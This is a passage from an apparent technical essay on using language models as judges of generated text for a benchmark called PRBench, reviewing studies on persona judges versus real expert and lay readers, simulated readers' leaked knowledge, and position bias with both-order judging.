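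A simpler example has two systems and a panel made up of equal numbers of engineers and enthusiasts:

| | Engineers | Enthusiasts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| System Y | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The systems have the same average, but X is the better choice when writing for engineers and Y is better for enthusiasts. The average also depends on who is on the panel. If engineers made up 70% of it and every judge's preferences stayed the same, X's score would rise to 62% and Y's would stay at 50%.

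Majority voting can hide even more. If engineers made up 60% of the panel and always preferred X's post, X would win every pair regardless of how the enthusiasts voted.

Zimmerman's panel for the children's novel shows how this can affect a decision. The 270 personas gave the book an average score of 7.9 out of 10, but the simulated reluctant readers, the struggling children it was mainly meant to help, gave it only 5.9. The parents, reading experts and school buyers who made up most of the panel all scored it at 8.0 or higher.

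Reporting each group separately avoids this problem, but each group's scores then need their own check against human ratings. In the interface study by Wu and colleagues, simulated users with high and low technical literacy ranked the models differently on how much control the interfaces gave users. The human ratings can't confirm this difference because the researchers compared the panel only with the average of all human raters.

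## Does a judge told to be an expert or a layperson choose as real ones do?

Giving a judge a persona can change a win rate by tens of percentage points without making the judge's choices more like those of real readers. To test whether the persona brings the judge closer to real readers, an evaluator has to collect choices from real members of the audience and count how often the judge agrees with them, with and without the persona. A judge that guesses between two texts will agree with anyone about half the time, so 60% agreement is a weak result. Real readers also disagree with one another, so 100% agreement is usually impossible.

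Experts and laypeople are both hard to simulate, because a model may lack knowledge that an expert would use and has to ignore knowledge that a layperson wouldn't have.

### Dietitians and psychologists

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, ran an early test with ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. They wrote 25 instructions for each field, on subjects such as food allergies and anxiety, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo respond to each. The experts picked the better response in every pair, as did ten laypeople per field, recruited online. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once told to act as an expert dietitian or psychologist.

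| Agreement between | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and GPT-4 without a persona | 64% | 60% |
| Experts and GPT-4 as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| Laypeople and GPT-4 without a persona | 80% | 80% |
| Laypeople and GPT-4 as an expert | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 agreed more with experts and less with laypeople when given the expert persona. The persona closed about a third of the gap between GPT-4's agreement with experts without a persona and the experts' agreement with each other.

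However, the evidence for this is very thin. All eight figures for GPT-4 are multiples of 4%, as they would be if each of the 25 instructions counted once. A 4-point gain would then come from a single instruction. The 68% would be 17 out of 25, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 83%, so even guessing could explain it.

Szymanski and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with laypeople significantly more often than with experts. If each instruction counts as one verdict, GPT-4 agreed with laypeople on 20 of 25 and with experts on 16, a difference that could easily be chance. Their calculation probably counted each person's verdicts separately, although everyone in a field judged the same 25 pairs. The difference is still plausible. They suggest that companies train chat models mostly on ordinary people's preferences, which would give a judge without a persona tastes closer to a layperson's.

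The experts and GPT-4 also answered narrower questions about each pair, and the persona had an uneven effect on how often they agreed. Agreement rose from 56% to 67% on accuracy in dietetics but fell from 70% to 40% on clarity in mental health. These questions, two per instruction, were spread over five categories, so each percentage is based on only about ten questions.

### What the experts noticed

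The experts' explanations are more informative than the percentages. The experts often rejected a response because it was wrong or dangerous. One dietitian objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates. A psychologist called one response harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 tended to miss such problems, and its explanations often just repeated details from the responses.

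GPT-4 also tended to judge more detailed responses as clearer, while the experts often wanted a short, simple response that a client could follow. One psychologist praised a brief response partly because a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder might worry needlessly if given more information.

Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the expert persona made GPT-4 favour technical language, which could explain why the persona did so badly on clarity in mental health. The model may associate psychologists with technical terms, but real psychologists know that these terms can confuse patients.

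The experts in this study chose on behalf of clients, while PRBench's simulated engineer chooses a post to read. Real engineers may well want technical language for themselves, but an evaluator who assumes that "professional" means "technical" should check this with professionals.

### Researchers and literature reviews

In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with newer models. They recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. These experts compared anonymous drafts of literature reviews, written by people or AI systems, and chose the better one on coverage, support for claims, structure, research suggestions and overall usefulness. They could also call a tie or reject both. The experts made about 3,000 judgements in total.

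An open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, then judged 500 of the pairs. It was prompted as an "expert evaluator for literature reviews" and told to judge usefulness from a researcher's perspective. It agreed with the experts on overall usefulness 60.6% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 86.1% of the time.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. When an expert called a tie or rejected both drafts, the judge got half a point whatever it chose, so it couldn't have reached 100%, though guessing would still have earned 50%. The judge's score was therefore less than a third of the way from guessing to the agreement between experts. GPT-4 with a persona had got about 70% of the way with the dietitians and 64% with the psychologists.

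The experts agreed with each other only 55.6% of the time on support for claims and on research suggestions. The judge agreed with them 55.4% of the time on claims and 62.0% on suggestions, so its low scores there may reflect disagreement among the experts as much as its own mistakes. On overall usefulness, however, the experts had a clear shared view, and the judge often chose differently.

A second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with Qwen on usefulness 74.7% of the time. The evaluators would have found this reassuring if they had checked the judges against each other instead of against people.

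The judge was most wrong about drafts written by people. Experts preferred the human draft in 696 of 904 decisive comparisons with AI systems (77%) and ranked human authors first among the ten sources, while the judge ranked them eighth. But the judge ranked the nine AI systems in almost the same order as the experts did, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped. An evaluator could have used this judge to compare AI systems with one another, but not to find out whether they had beaten people, which is the comparison PRBench's win rates make.

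### Teaching the judge with expert votes

Zhao and colleagues improved the judge by adding up to nine examples to its prompt. Three were expert verdicts on drafts with a similar structure, and three were verdicts on drafts about similar topics. The last three were research gaps taken from reviews by human experts, to show the judge what a good suggestion looks like. They call the result LitJudge.

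The table shows how closely each judge's ranking of the ten sources by overall usefulness matched the experts' ranking. A correlation of 1 means an identical order.

| Judge | Expert role only | With selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Qwen reached 0.63 with randomly chosen examples, so about half of its improvement came from having any examples and the rest from choosing relevant ones.

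The choice of model mattered just as much. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well without examples as Qwen did with them. The poor headline result is therefore partly specific to Qwen, and evaluators who read that "LLM judges" fail on literature reviews should check which models were tested.

These correlations compare rankings, so they don't measure how often the improved judge agreed with experts on a single pair. With only ten sources, one badly misplaced source has a large effect on the correlation. The examples and the test came from the same 500 pairs, which could have inflated LitJudge's results, although Zhao and colleagues found that the gains held in areas of AI research that the examples didn't cover. In a small trial with biology reviews, the correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.88.

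OpenAI also trained an automated grader for GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the grader agreed with human experts in about 66% of comparisons, while two experts agreed in about 71%. This gap is much smaller than Qwen's, partly because the GDPval experts agreed with each other less often.

### What a reference answer adds

The judge that agreed most often with human experts was given a reference answer written by an expert. *DeepSpecs* (Manvattira, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that answers technical questions about 5G mobile networks. The judge is told that it is an expert in 5G, shown the question, the reference answer and two candidate answers, and asked to choose the more accurate and helpful candidate. Human experts judged 144 of the same pairs and agreed with it on 133 (92.4%). Most of the disagreements were close calls.

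The reference answer might help a judge more than the role does. Suppose the two candidate answers cite different clauses of a 5G standard, and only one clause is correct. The words "you are an expert in 5G" can make the judge give more weight to precision and less to a friendly tone. They may also prompt it to use facts from its training that it would otherwise have ignored. But if the model never learned which clause applies, no role can supply that information, and the judge has to rely on which answer sounds more confident or detailed. If the prompt includes the correct clause, the judge only needs to check which candidate matches it, which a careful person with no knowledge of 5G could also do.

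Manvattira and colleagues gave the judge the reference answer in every comparison, though, so we can't tell how much of the 92.4% agreement came from it and how much from the role or the type of question. In describing the human check, they also don't report how often the experts agreed with each other. Guessing may be the wrong baseline too, because some of the systems they tested beat GPT-4o's answers more than 90% of the time. If many of the 144 pairs were that one-sided, a judge that always picked the stronger system would also have agreed with the experts most of the time.

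A reference answer is most useful for questions that have a correct answer. Two posts about REPA can both be accurate, yet engineers may like one much more than the other. An evaluator can give the judge the paper or a list of its key facts to help it assess accuracy. For the rest of the judgement, choices by real engineers are more useful, as the expert votes were for LitJudge. The professional prompt in PRBench includes neither source material nor engineers' choices, so its simulated "engineer" depends on a role, a list of criteria and whatever the model already knows about the paper.

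### Ordinary people and hidden fees

For lay personas, the most direct comparison between two human groups comes from law. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published experiments with AI models in place of the participants. In one, a consumer discovers a $2.99 charge on every payment. A flyer and a salesperson had promised no fees, but the fine print allowed them. In the original experiment, both laypeople and people with legal training rated from 1 to 7 how far the consumer had consented, how fair the fee was and how likely a court was to enforce it.

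Eight models answered first with no persona, and then as 127 invented members of the US public with ages, incomes, religions and personalities. All eight rated the fee highest on whether it was enforceable, next on whether it had been agreed to, and lowest on whether it was fair. Laypeople and the legally trained group both gave this same order, so the order alone doesn't show which group the models resembled.

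Arbel therefore measured how far each model's average ratings were from each group's. With personas, five of the eight models were closer to the laypeople than to the legally trained group, which could easily be chance. But adding the personas brought the average model about 0.3 points closer to the lay ratings on each question. Six of the eight moved closer, and the overall shift was only just statistically significant. Their distance from the legally trained group did not change significantly.

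The study found that lay personas had a small effect in the intended direction. It did not test whether a lawyer persona would make the models judge more like lawyers, because every persona was an ordinary member of the public.

Another of the three experiments shows that a persona can match people's priorities but exaggerate them. Participants read about accidents and rated, on a 21-point scale, how negligent someone was for not taking a precaution. The table gives the average increase in the rating when the precaution was common instead of rare, or cheap instead of expensive.

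| Precaution | People | Models without personas | Models with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 5.0 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| Cheap | 1.1 | 6.8 | 4.4 |

What others do influenced both people and models more than cost did. Personas brought the models closer to people on the effect of cost, which was too small in people to be statistically significant, but moved them further from people on the effect of what others do.

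A judge simulating the public could rank the audience's priorities correctly and still report a misleading win rate if it exaggerates their strength. For example, it might favour wonder over rigour, as the public does, but give wonder so much weight that a post with a dazzling opening wins nearly every time.

### Fifth-graders who get everything right

Judging whether a post is easy to follow depends much more on the limits of a reader's understanding than an opinion about a hidden fee does. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) tested whether models can simulate limited understanding. They used about 71,800 answers from 2,359 Norwegian primary-school pupils to questions about short texts. They had six models answer the same questions as a typical fifth-grader, with a prompt warning that such a pupil "may not always answer correctly".

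Real pupils answered 68.7% correctly. The simulated ones scored between 95.6% and 98.5%.

Newer and more capable models tended to be less realistic. GPT-4o-mini scored 95.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 97.4%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most accurate model, had the spread of scores furthest from the children's. Random guessing, which averaged 37.8%, produced a spread closer to the children's than any model did. Switching the instructions to Norwegian didn't solve the problem. A prompt describing a below-average pupil worked for one of the two models tried but had little effect on the other.

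Taking the text away did help. Balog and Bakken had each model write down at most four facts from the passage, then answer the questions while seeing only those facts. For the best model, this cut the gap between simulated and real average scores from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1. Keeping four facts at random worked about as well as letting the model choose the most important ones, so the improvement seems to have come from the limit itself. The finding supports restricting what a simulated reader can see instead of merely describing what it shouldn't know. Background knowledge would be harder to restrict, because it is part of the model rather than the prompt.

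Chart reading gives a similar result. Panda (2026), in *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, had Claude 4.6 Sonnet take an established 53-question test as personas with low, medium and high skill at reading charts. The low-skill persona was supposed to struggle with anything beyond simple bar charts and to confuse axis labels with values. It represented roughly the bottom 16% of people, who get at most about half of the questions right, and the high-skill persona roughly the top 16%, who get at least 78%.

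Given images of the charts, both personas scored 75%. With no persona, the model scored 69%, closer to the human average of about 65%. The personas also did poorly on a task that people found fairly easy, which was spotting clusters in a chart. People got 74% correct, while all three personas got 50%. Overall, the model's answers matched the human ones more closely without a persona than with any of the three.

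Panda also had the personas rate how attractive three charts were, a task more like choosing between posts. All three personas put the charts in the same order as people did, while the model without a persona got the order wrong. But the personas rated the two least popular charts 0.8 to 1.4 points higher than people had on a seven-point scale. Since three charts can be ordered in only six ways, the matching order may be luck, but personas may also be better at imitating people's tastes than their lack of ability.

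### Knowing what the reader doesn't know

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026), a paper on simulated learners, calls what went wrong with the fifth-graders "competence leakage", in which the model expresses knowledge or reasoning that its assigned character shouldn't have.

Models sometimes fail to play a character even when they understand it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested models with scenes in which a character can't hear a conversation or doesn't speak its language. Most of the open-weight models correctly identified what the character could perceive, but still used the hidden information in most of their replies.

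A judge could make the same mistake with a post about REPA. Asked directly, it might answer that a beginner won't know what a diffusion model is. But when told to choose as that beginner, it might still pick a post that uses the term without explaining it, because the judge itself needs no explanation.

Changing the judge's point of view may not help much either. In the same study, models leaked almost as much when writing a character's line from the point of view of the scene's author as when playing the character. That suggests a judge choosing *for* beginners, like PRBench's science communicator, could have the same trouble as one choosing *as* a beginner. But writing dialogue and comparing texts are different tasks, and a communicator has a reason to think explicitly about what the audience won't understand.

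*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models trained only to continue text can reproduce many typical human mistakes, though usually less often than people make them. To correct this, it proposes a second model that estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a particular fact. If the estimate is 30%, the simulated person would be allowed to use the fact 30% of the time. If the estimates were accurate, a simulated audience would include both readers who know a term and readers who don't.

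None of these studies had a model choose between two explanations as a layperson and then compared its choices with those of real laypeople. Szymanski and colleagues came closest, but they compared their lay participants' choices with those of a plain judge and an expert judge. It is therefore uncertain how much leaked knowledge distorts a broad-audience win rate. The distortion is probably largest when a post is hard to follow and smallest when both posts are simple.

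### People who edit less than the model does

Simulated people may also try harder than real ones. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), GPT-4o and human participants edited AI-written summaries for a particular audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. After each edit, software tried to learn the editor's preferences and write a better summary the next time.

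GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent than the human ones. Its versions for children averaged 157 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 88 for the human versions, and scored 76.8 on a standard readability scale, compared with 63.6 (higher means easier). Many people just deleted sentences, while GPT-4o rewrote the text in a more childlike style.

This changed the experiment's conclusion. With simulated editors, two methods of learning preferences beat a version that learned nothing after just one example. With people, one method brought no significant improvement. The other did, but Gröner and Chiou distrust that result because its eight participants seemed tired and mostly just cut sentences. They concluded that neither method was worth the extra computation.

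The researchers excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, either for rushing or for leaving the first summary unchanged, which weakens the human results. GPT-4o is now an old model, and editing is a different task from choosing between two texts. Still, simulated readers could distort a win rate in a similar way. A judge reads both posts to the end and can always find some reason to prefer one, even when a busy engineer would have noticed no difference or scrolled past both.

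### Right on average, wrong on each pair

A simulated audience can match real readers' average win rate and still choose differently from them on individual pairs. Suppose 90% of real readers prefer the machine's post in half of the pairs and 30% prefer it in the other half, so the machine's win rate is 60%. The table compares three judges.

| Judge | Win rate | Agreement with a random reader |
|---|---|---|
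| Ignores the posts and picks the machine's 60% of the time | 60% | 52% |
| Always picks the majority's favourite | 50% | 80% |
| Picks each post as often as readers do | 60% | 70% |

The judge that ignores the posts gives the correct win rate, although its individual verdicts are almost worthless. The judge with the highest agreement gives the wrong win rate because it always picks the majority's choice, whether 90% or 70% of readers prefer it. Only the third judge behaves like a real reader, and it agrees with readers exactly as often as two random readers agree with each other. An evaluator therefore can't choose a judge by its average win rate alone or by its agreement alone.

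Balog and Bakken found the same conflict in their data. They randomly changed simulated pupils' correct answers to wrong ones until the average matched, but the simulation then carried almost no information about which questions real children found hard. Limiting the model's memory raised a similar problem. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated and real pupils found the same questions hard.

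| Simulation | Gap from real average (points) | Correlation with question difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 28.5 | 0.29 |
| Four facts from the whole text | 3.1 | 0.30 |
| Two facts selected for each question | 23.8 | 0.45 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.41 |
| Another group of real pupils | 2.6 | 0.90 |

The version with four facts had nearly the right average but predicted poorly which questions were hard. Selecting two facts for each question predicted this somewhat better but left the average far too high. Random guessing predicted difficulty surprisingly well, probably because questions with more possible answers are harder for both guessers and children. Only the other real pupils did well on both measures.

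Mistakes on individual pairs have little effect on an overall win rate if they favour each side equally often, but they seriously distort it if they mostly favour one side, as they did when Qwen judged drafts by people and machines. An evaluator choosing the better of two posts to publish, however, needs the individual verdicts to be right.

Simulated readers may also vary less than real ones. Real pupils ranged from weak to excellent, while nearly all the simulated pupils were close to perfect. Running one persona prompt 200 times may likewise produce 200 readers with nearly the same taste.

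## Does the order of the two texts change the winner?

Suppose a judge compares two texts, labeled Post A and Post B, and picks Post A. The evaluator swaps the texts but leaves the labels in place, and the judge picks Post A again. It has now chosen each text once, so something other than the texts affected its answers. If the cause is where a text appears in the prompt, the judge has position bias.

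### Flips and lopsided choices

The simplest measure of order effects is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different text when the order is swapped. The other common measure is how far the share of first-position picks is from 50%. If a judge sees every pair in both orders, each text comes first once, so an unbiased judge should pick the first position half the time.

The flip rate and the excess of first-position picks can be very different. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders and changes its winner on 20 of them. If it always picks the text shown first on those 20 pairs, it picks the first position in 120 of 200 judgments, which is 10 percentage points above half. If it always picks the text shown first on 10 of them and the text shown second on the other 10, the excess is zero, but the flip rate is still 20%. Without ties, the excess can never be more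 than half the flip rate.

Some flips are random, and an evaluator can estimate how often these happen by repeating prompts unchanged. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) did this with three models that return choices and probabilities without writing text. Across these repeats, two of the models switched their choice 1.7 to 3.2% of the time, and the third almost never did.

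In a test that varied the labels separately from the positions, one model, Clef Flash, had no measurable preference for either position when comparing jokes or summaries. But it favored label A by 8.6 points for jokes and label B by 8.2 points for summaries. An ordinary swap changes both a text's position and its label, so it balances both effects.

Order can affect people too, although they were fairly consistent in one multilingual study. *PARIKSHA* (2024) repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the options reversed, and both the human annotators and the LLM judge gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average.

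### From early ChatGPT to current judges

Early judges were far less consistent. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare answers to 80 questions. With ChatGPT as the judge, answers from the open model Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT's own answers 2.5% of the time when they came first and 82.5% when they came second. GPT-4 favored the first answer instead, so Vicuna won 51.3% of the time when its answers came first and 23.8% when they came second. The prompt told both judges not to let the order affect their verdicts.

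Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 judges in *Judging the Judges*. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each chose the same answer in both orders 82% of the time, compared with 57% for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. The best judges gave the same answer at least 95% of the time when a prompt was repeated, so randomness couldn't explain most of the choices that changed with the order. A judge's preference for the first or second text also depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no such preference on MT-Bench but clearly favoured the second text on a software development benchmark.

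*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the broadest recent test, covering 21 judges released up to March 2026. The 17 judges that were also given a flip test had an average flip rate of 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows seven of these judges.

| Judge | Flips, MT-Bench | Flips, JudgeBench | Distance from 50% first choices, MT-Bench |
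|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% | 5.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 8.3 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 4.7 points |
| Minimax M2.7 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 2.0 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% | 19.2 points |

Across all 21 judges, the last measure ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Minimax and Qwen flipped about equally often on MT-Bench, but only Qwen had a strong lean. Qwen was also the most repeatable judge, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for reliability when it judged the same prompts again, so an evaluator who checked only repeatability would have ranked it first.

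Several figures in the last column are more than half the flip rate, which is impossible if the judge always picks a winner. MT-Bench allows ties, which may have pushed the share of first choices away from 50% without any position bias. The flip rates are therefore easier to interpret than the last column.

Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the models' reasoning where possible, which may have made some judges look worse than they would in normal use. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that position effects nearly disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering, although it tested general tasks rather than pairwise judging. Small judges used without reasoning remain a particular risk. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three of them gave inconsistent verdicts on 25%, 44% and 76% of pairs when the two texts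 swapped places.

An evaluator also cannot assume that the first text has the advantage. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most early judges favoured it. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), when order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on a pair of summaries, the model chose whichever summary came second in 794 cases and whichever came first in only one.

### Why close pairs flip most

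Position affects the result most when the judge rates the two texts nearly equal. Suppose first position adds 1.0 to a text's log-odds of winning, and second position subtracts 1.0. If the two texts are equally good, moving one from second to first raises its chance of winning from 27% to 73%. If one text is better by enough to add 3.0 to its log-odds, the same move raises its chance only from 88% to 98%.

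Wang and colleagues found that swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict more often when the two texts were close in quality. GPT-4 picked a different winner on 37 of 80 questions when comparing Vicuna with the similarly strong ChatGPT, but on only 4 when comparing Vicuna with the much weaker Alpaca-13B. Shi and colleagues found the same relationship across their judges, and that prompt length made little difference.

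The effect of order depends on how close the texts seem *to the judge*. This may explain why Llama and GPT-4o-mini flipped much more often on JudgeBench, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 flipped less. A strong judge can identify the correct answer, so the pair doesn't seem close. A weaker judge that can't may choose by position. Similarly, a judge that can't predict which of two posts engineers would prefer may choose by position even if real engineers have a clear favourite.

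Position bias is most troublesome when a candidate is nearly as good as its reference. If the judge favors whichever text comes first, an evaluator who always puts the candidate first could report a comfortable win for a slightly worse text. A mid-strength reference is best at separating systems, but it produces more close pairs than a very weak or very strong one, so controlling for order matters more.

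### Judging each pair in both orders

The usual remedy is both-order judging, the method PRBench uses, in which a split decision counts as a tie. Suppose the candidate is slightly better than the reference, and its merit adds 0.4 to its log-odds of winning. Without position bias, it would win 60% of the time. Now let first position add 1.0 and second position subtract 1.0:

$$P(\text{win when first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.4+1.0)}} \approx 80\%$$

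$$P(\text{win when second}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.4-1.0)}} \approx 35\%$$

With a fixed order, the evaluator would report either 80% or 35%, and the second figure would make the better text look worse.

If the two verdicts on each pair are independent, the candidate wins both with probability 0.80 × 0.35, or 28%. It loses both 13% of the time, and the remaining 59% are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 58%, close to the unbiased 60%. Dropping ties gives 28/(28 + 13), or about 68%.

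The 69% is too high because a candidate now has to win in both orders to count as a winner. If the two judgments are independent, the odds of two wins against two losses are the square of the candidate's unbiased odds, whatever the size of the position bias. This doubles the candidate's merit from 0.4 to 0.8 in log-odds, which corresponds to a win rate of 69%.

Real verdicts on the same pair are unlikely to be independent, since a candidate that wins from second position will usually win from first position too. If it always does, it wins both verdicts 35% of the time, loses both 20% and ties 45%. Dropping the ties then gives a win rate of 64%. Giving ties half credit still yields 58%, because this method averages the win rates in the two orders, however the verdicts are related.

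Half credit removes the advantage of either position, but it doesn't restore the judge's ability to tell the texts apart. If position added or subtracted 3.0 instead of 1.0, the candidate would win 97% of the time when shown first and 7% when shown second. Its average would be only 52%, so its real advantage would almost disappear from the score.

If the judge reports probabilities, the evaluator can also correct for position bias by adjusting them. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) multiplies the odds of the first text by a constant, chosen so that both positions win equally often overall. In the example, the right constant is $e^{-1.0}$, which turns both the 80% and the 35% into 60%. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) adds a position term to the Bradley-Terry model, so that each pair needs only one call. Both corrections assume the bias is the same for every pair, an assumption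 that isn't needed when each pair is judged in both orders.

A published win rate can also hide how often order mattered. On PRBench, GPT-5-nano's 52.0% with the simulated broad audience is 66.5 out of 128. That could mean 66 wins, 1 tie and 61 losses, or 20 wins, 93 ties and 15 losses. The judge would have picked the same text in both orders for 127 pairs in the first case, but for only 35 in the second. Evaluators should report the number of split decisions along with the score.

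### When swapping seems to make judges worse

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, a paper that shares its main title with the one by Shi and colleagues, compared nine ways of reducing bias in five judges. One was both-order judging. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial attractions, this significantly reduced three judges' agreement with the correct labels:

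| Judge | One order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% |

The main reason is that every LLMBar pair has a correct winner, and Soumik counted a tie as a wrong answer. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 65 of 100 pairs, wrong in both on 15, and changes its answer with the order on 20. A single call would get about half of those 20 right, for a total of 75%. Judging in both orders turns all 20 into ties, so the score falls to 65%.

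The judge hasn't become worse at comparing texts, and it would still score 75% if ties earned half credit. Soumik rejects half credit because many users need a definite verdict. That makes sense for someone choosing which of two posts to publish, but a win rate can be calculated without a winner for every pair.

On MT-Bench, judging each pair in both orders slightly raised agreement for all five judges, the opposite of the result on the other benchmark, because 97 of Soumik's 400 pairs had a tie as the correct label. None of the gains was significant after correction for multiple tests. The two benchmarks show that the measured effect of swapping depends heavily on how many ties the correct labels contain.

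Soumik also reports that position bias is now negligible, at 0.04 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, but the test used pairs of identical texts, where a judge can simply call a tie. When GPT-4o judged different texts on MT-Bench, it called 14 ties in one order, while judging in both orders produced 83. Roughly a sixth of its verdicts therefore seem to have depended on the order or chance. Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, so the judges are older than the paper's date suggests.

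The strategy with the highest agreement combined both orders with a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4, ties fell from 131 with plain swapping to 50 with this strategy, which Soumik attributes to fewer flips. But in a single order, Claude had called 98 ties with the basic prompt and only 14 when asked to reason step by step, so the combined strategy's prompt may mostly have made it less likely to call a tie. None of the other four judges had fewer ties with the combined strategy than with plain swapping.

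### Random order and panels of judges

Showing each pair once in a random order takes half as many judgments as showing it twice. On average it also gives 58% in the worked example, because the candidate comes first about half the time. The table compares this with other methods. The panels are assumed to have three judges that share the same bias and vote independently.

| Method | Calls per pair | Expected win rate |
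|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 1 | 60% |
| Candidate always first | 1 | 80% |
| Candidate always second | 1 | 35% |
| Random order | 1 | 58% |
| Both orders, half credit for ties | 2 | 58% |
| Both orders, ties dropped | 2 | 64–69% |
| Majority of three judges, candidate always first | 3 | 90% |
| Majority of three judges, random order | 3 | 59% |

Judging each pair once in a random order is less precise than judging it in both orders. On 128 pairs, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points for random order and 2.8 to 3.2 for both orders. Using the second set of calls to judge 128 new pairs, each in a random order, would reduce the standard error to 3.1 points. Adding papers may therefore be just as useful as swapping when more are available, but swapping is better if the benchmark is fixed at 128 papers.

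Swapping also shows which verdicts depend on order. Wang and colleagues collected six GPT-4 verdicts per question, three in each order, and had people judge the 20% of questions with the most mixed verdicts. This raised agreement with the majority human verdict from 62.5% to 73.8%. Without human help, six verdicts in one random order cost the same as three in each order but agreed 60.9% of the time, compared with 62.5%. This difference is about one question out of 80, so it is weak evidence that swapping improves individual verdicts.

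Adding judges does not reliably remove order bias. If three judges all favour the first text, a majority vote strengthens the bias, raising the candidate's win rate from 80% to 90% when it comes first and lowering it from 35% to 29% when it comes second. Judges with opposite biases may cancel each other out, but an evaluator has to measure those biases to know. Nor do more judges necessarily match human preferences better. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), majority votes by five, nine and twelve models all agreed with human preferences slightly less well than the best single model did.

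An evaluator who wants a panel should therefore still vary the order. Showing both orders to three judges takes six calls per pair, but this often costs little. Soumik estimates that the combined strategy, including both orders, costs about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4. At those prices, judging PRBench's 128 core papers for two audiences would cost about $0.26 per system with Gemini or $3.84 with Claude.

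### Position bias and the audience

No published study appears to have measured position bias separately for each audience persona. In *Searching for Sound-Meaning Collisions*, Taylor, Brikman and Awate (2026) had judges rank French translations of English puns in the roles of a comedian, a linguist, an editor and a translator. The order of the translations still influenced the rankings after shuffling, but the paper doesn't report the effect for each persona. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges without personas on five criteria, such as relevance and naturalness, and found that the preference for the first position varied by criterion.

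Position bias could easily vary between audiences, since their prompts often use different criteria. It would also be stronger for an audience whose preferences are hard for the judge to predict, because more pairs would seem nearly tied.

Judging each pair in both orders wouldn't fully remove the effect of position bias. Suppose a candidate text's merit adds 1.4 to its log-odds of winning with both engineers and enthusiasts, so its unbiased win rate is 80% with each. If position adds or subtracts 1.0 under the engineer prompt and 2.0 under the enthusiast prompt, the text's win rates averaged over both orders are 76% and 66%. Position bias alone would cause this 10-point gap, but it would look like a difference in taste.

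PRBench's judge has already compared every pair of posts in both orders for each audience. Publishing how often the two orders gave different results for each audience, and how many of those results favoured the post shown first, would show whether the judge's position bias differs between audiences.

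## Do longer texts win because they are longer?

A longer text can win a comparison because it contains more, because it sounds as if it does, or just because it takes up more space. Suppose a post announces a faster way to train a model, and its writer adds one of these:

| Addition | Example |
|---|---|
| Useful content | "Training takes three hours instead of nine." |
| Elaboration | "This carefully designed approach addresses a long-standing challenge in the field." |
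| Padding | "In other words, training is faster. Models train more quickly." |

Counting words can't show whether a judge is right to prefer a longer post. A judge that picks the post with the training times over the original may be right, but a judge that picks either of the others over the original probably has verbosity bias, because the extra words tell the reader almost nothing new.

### Early tests of length

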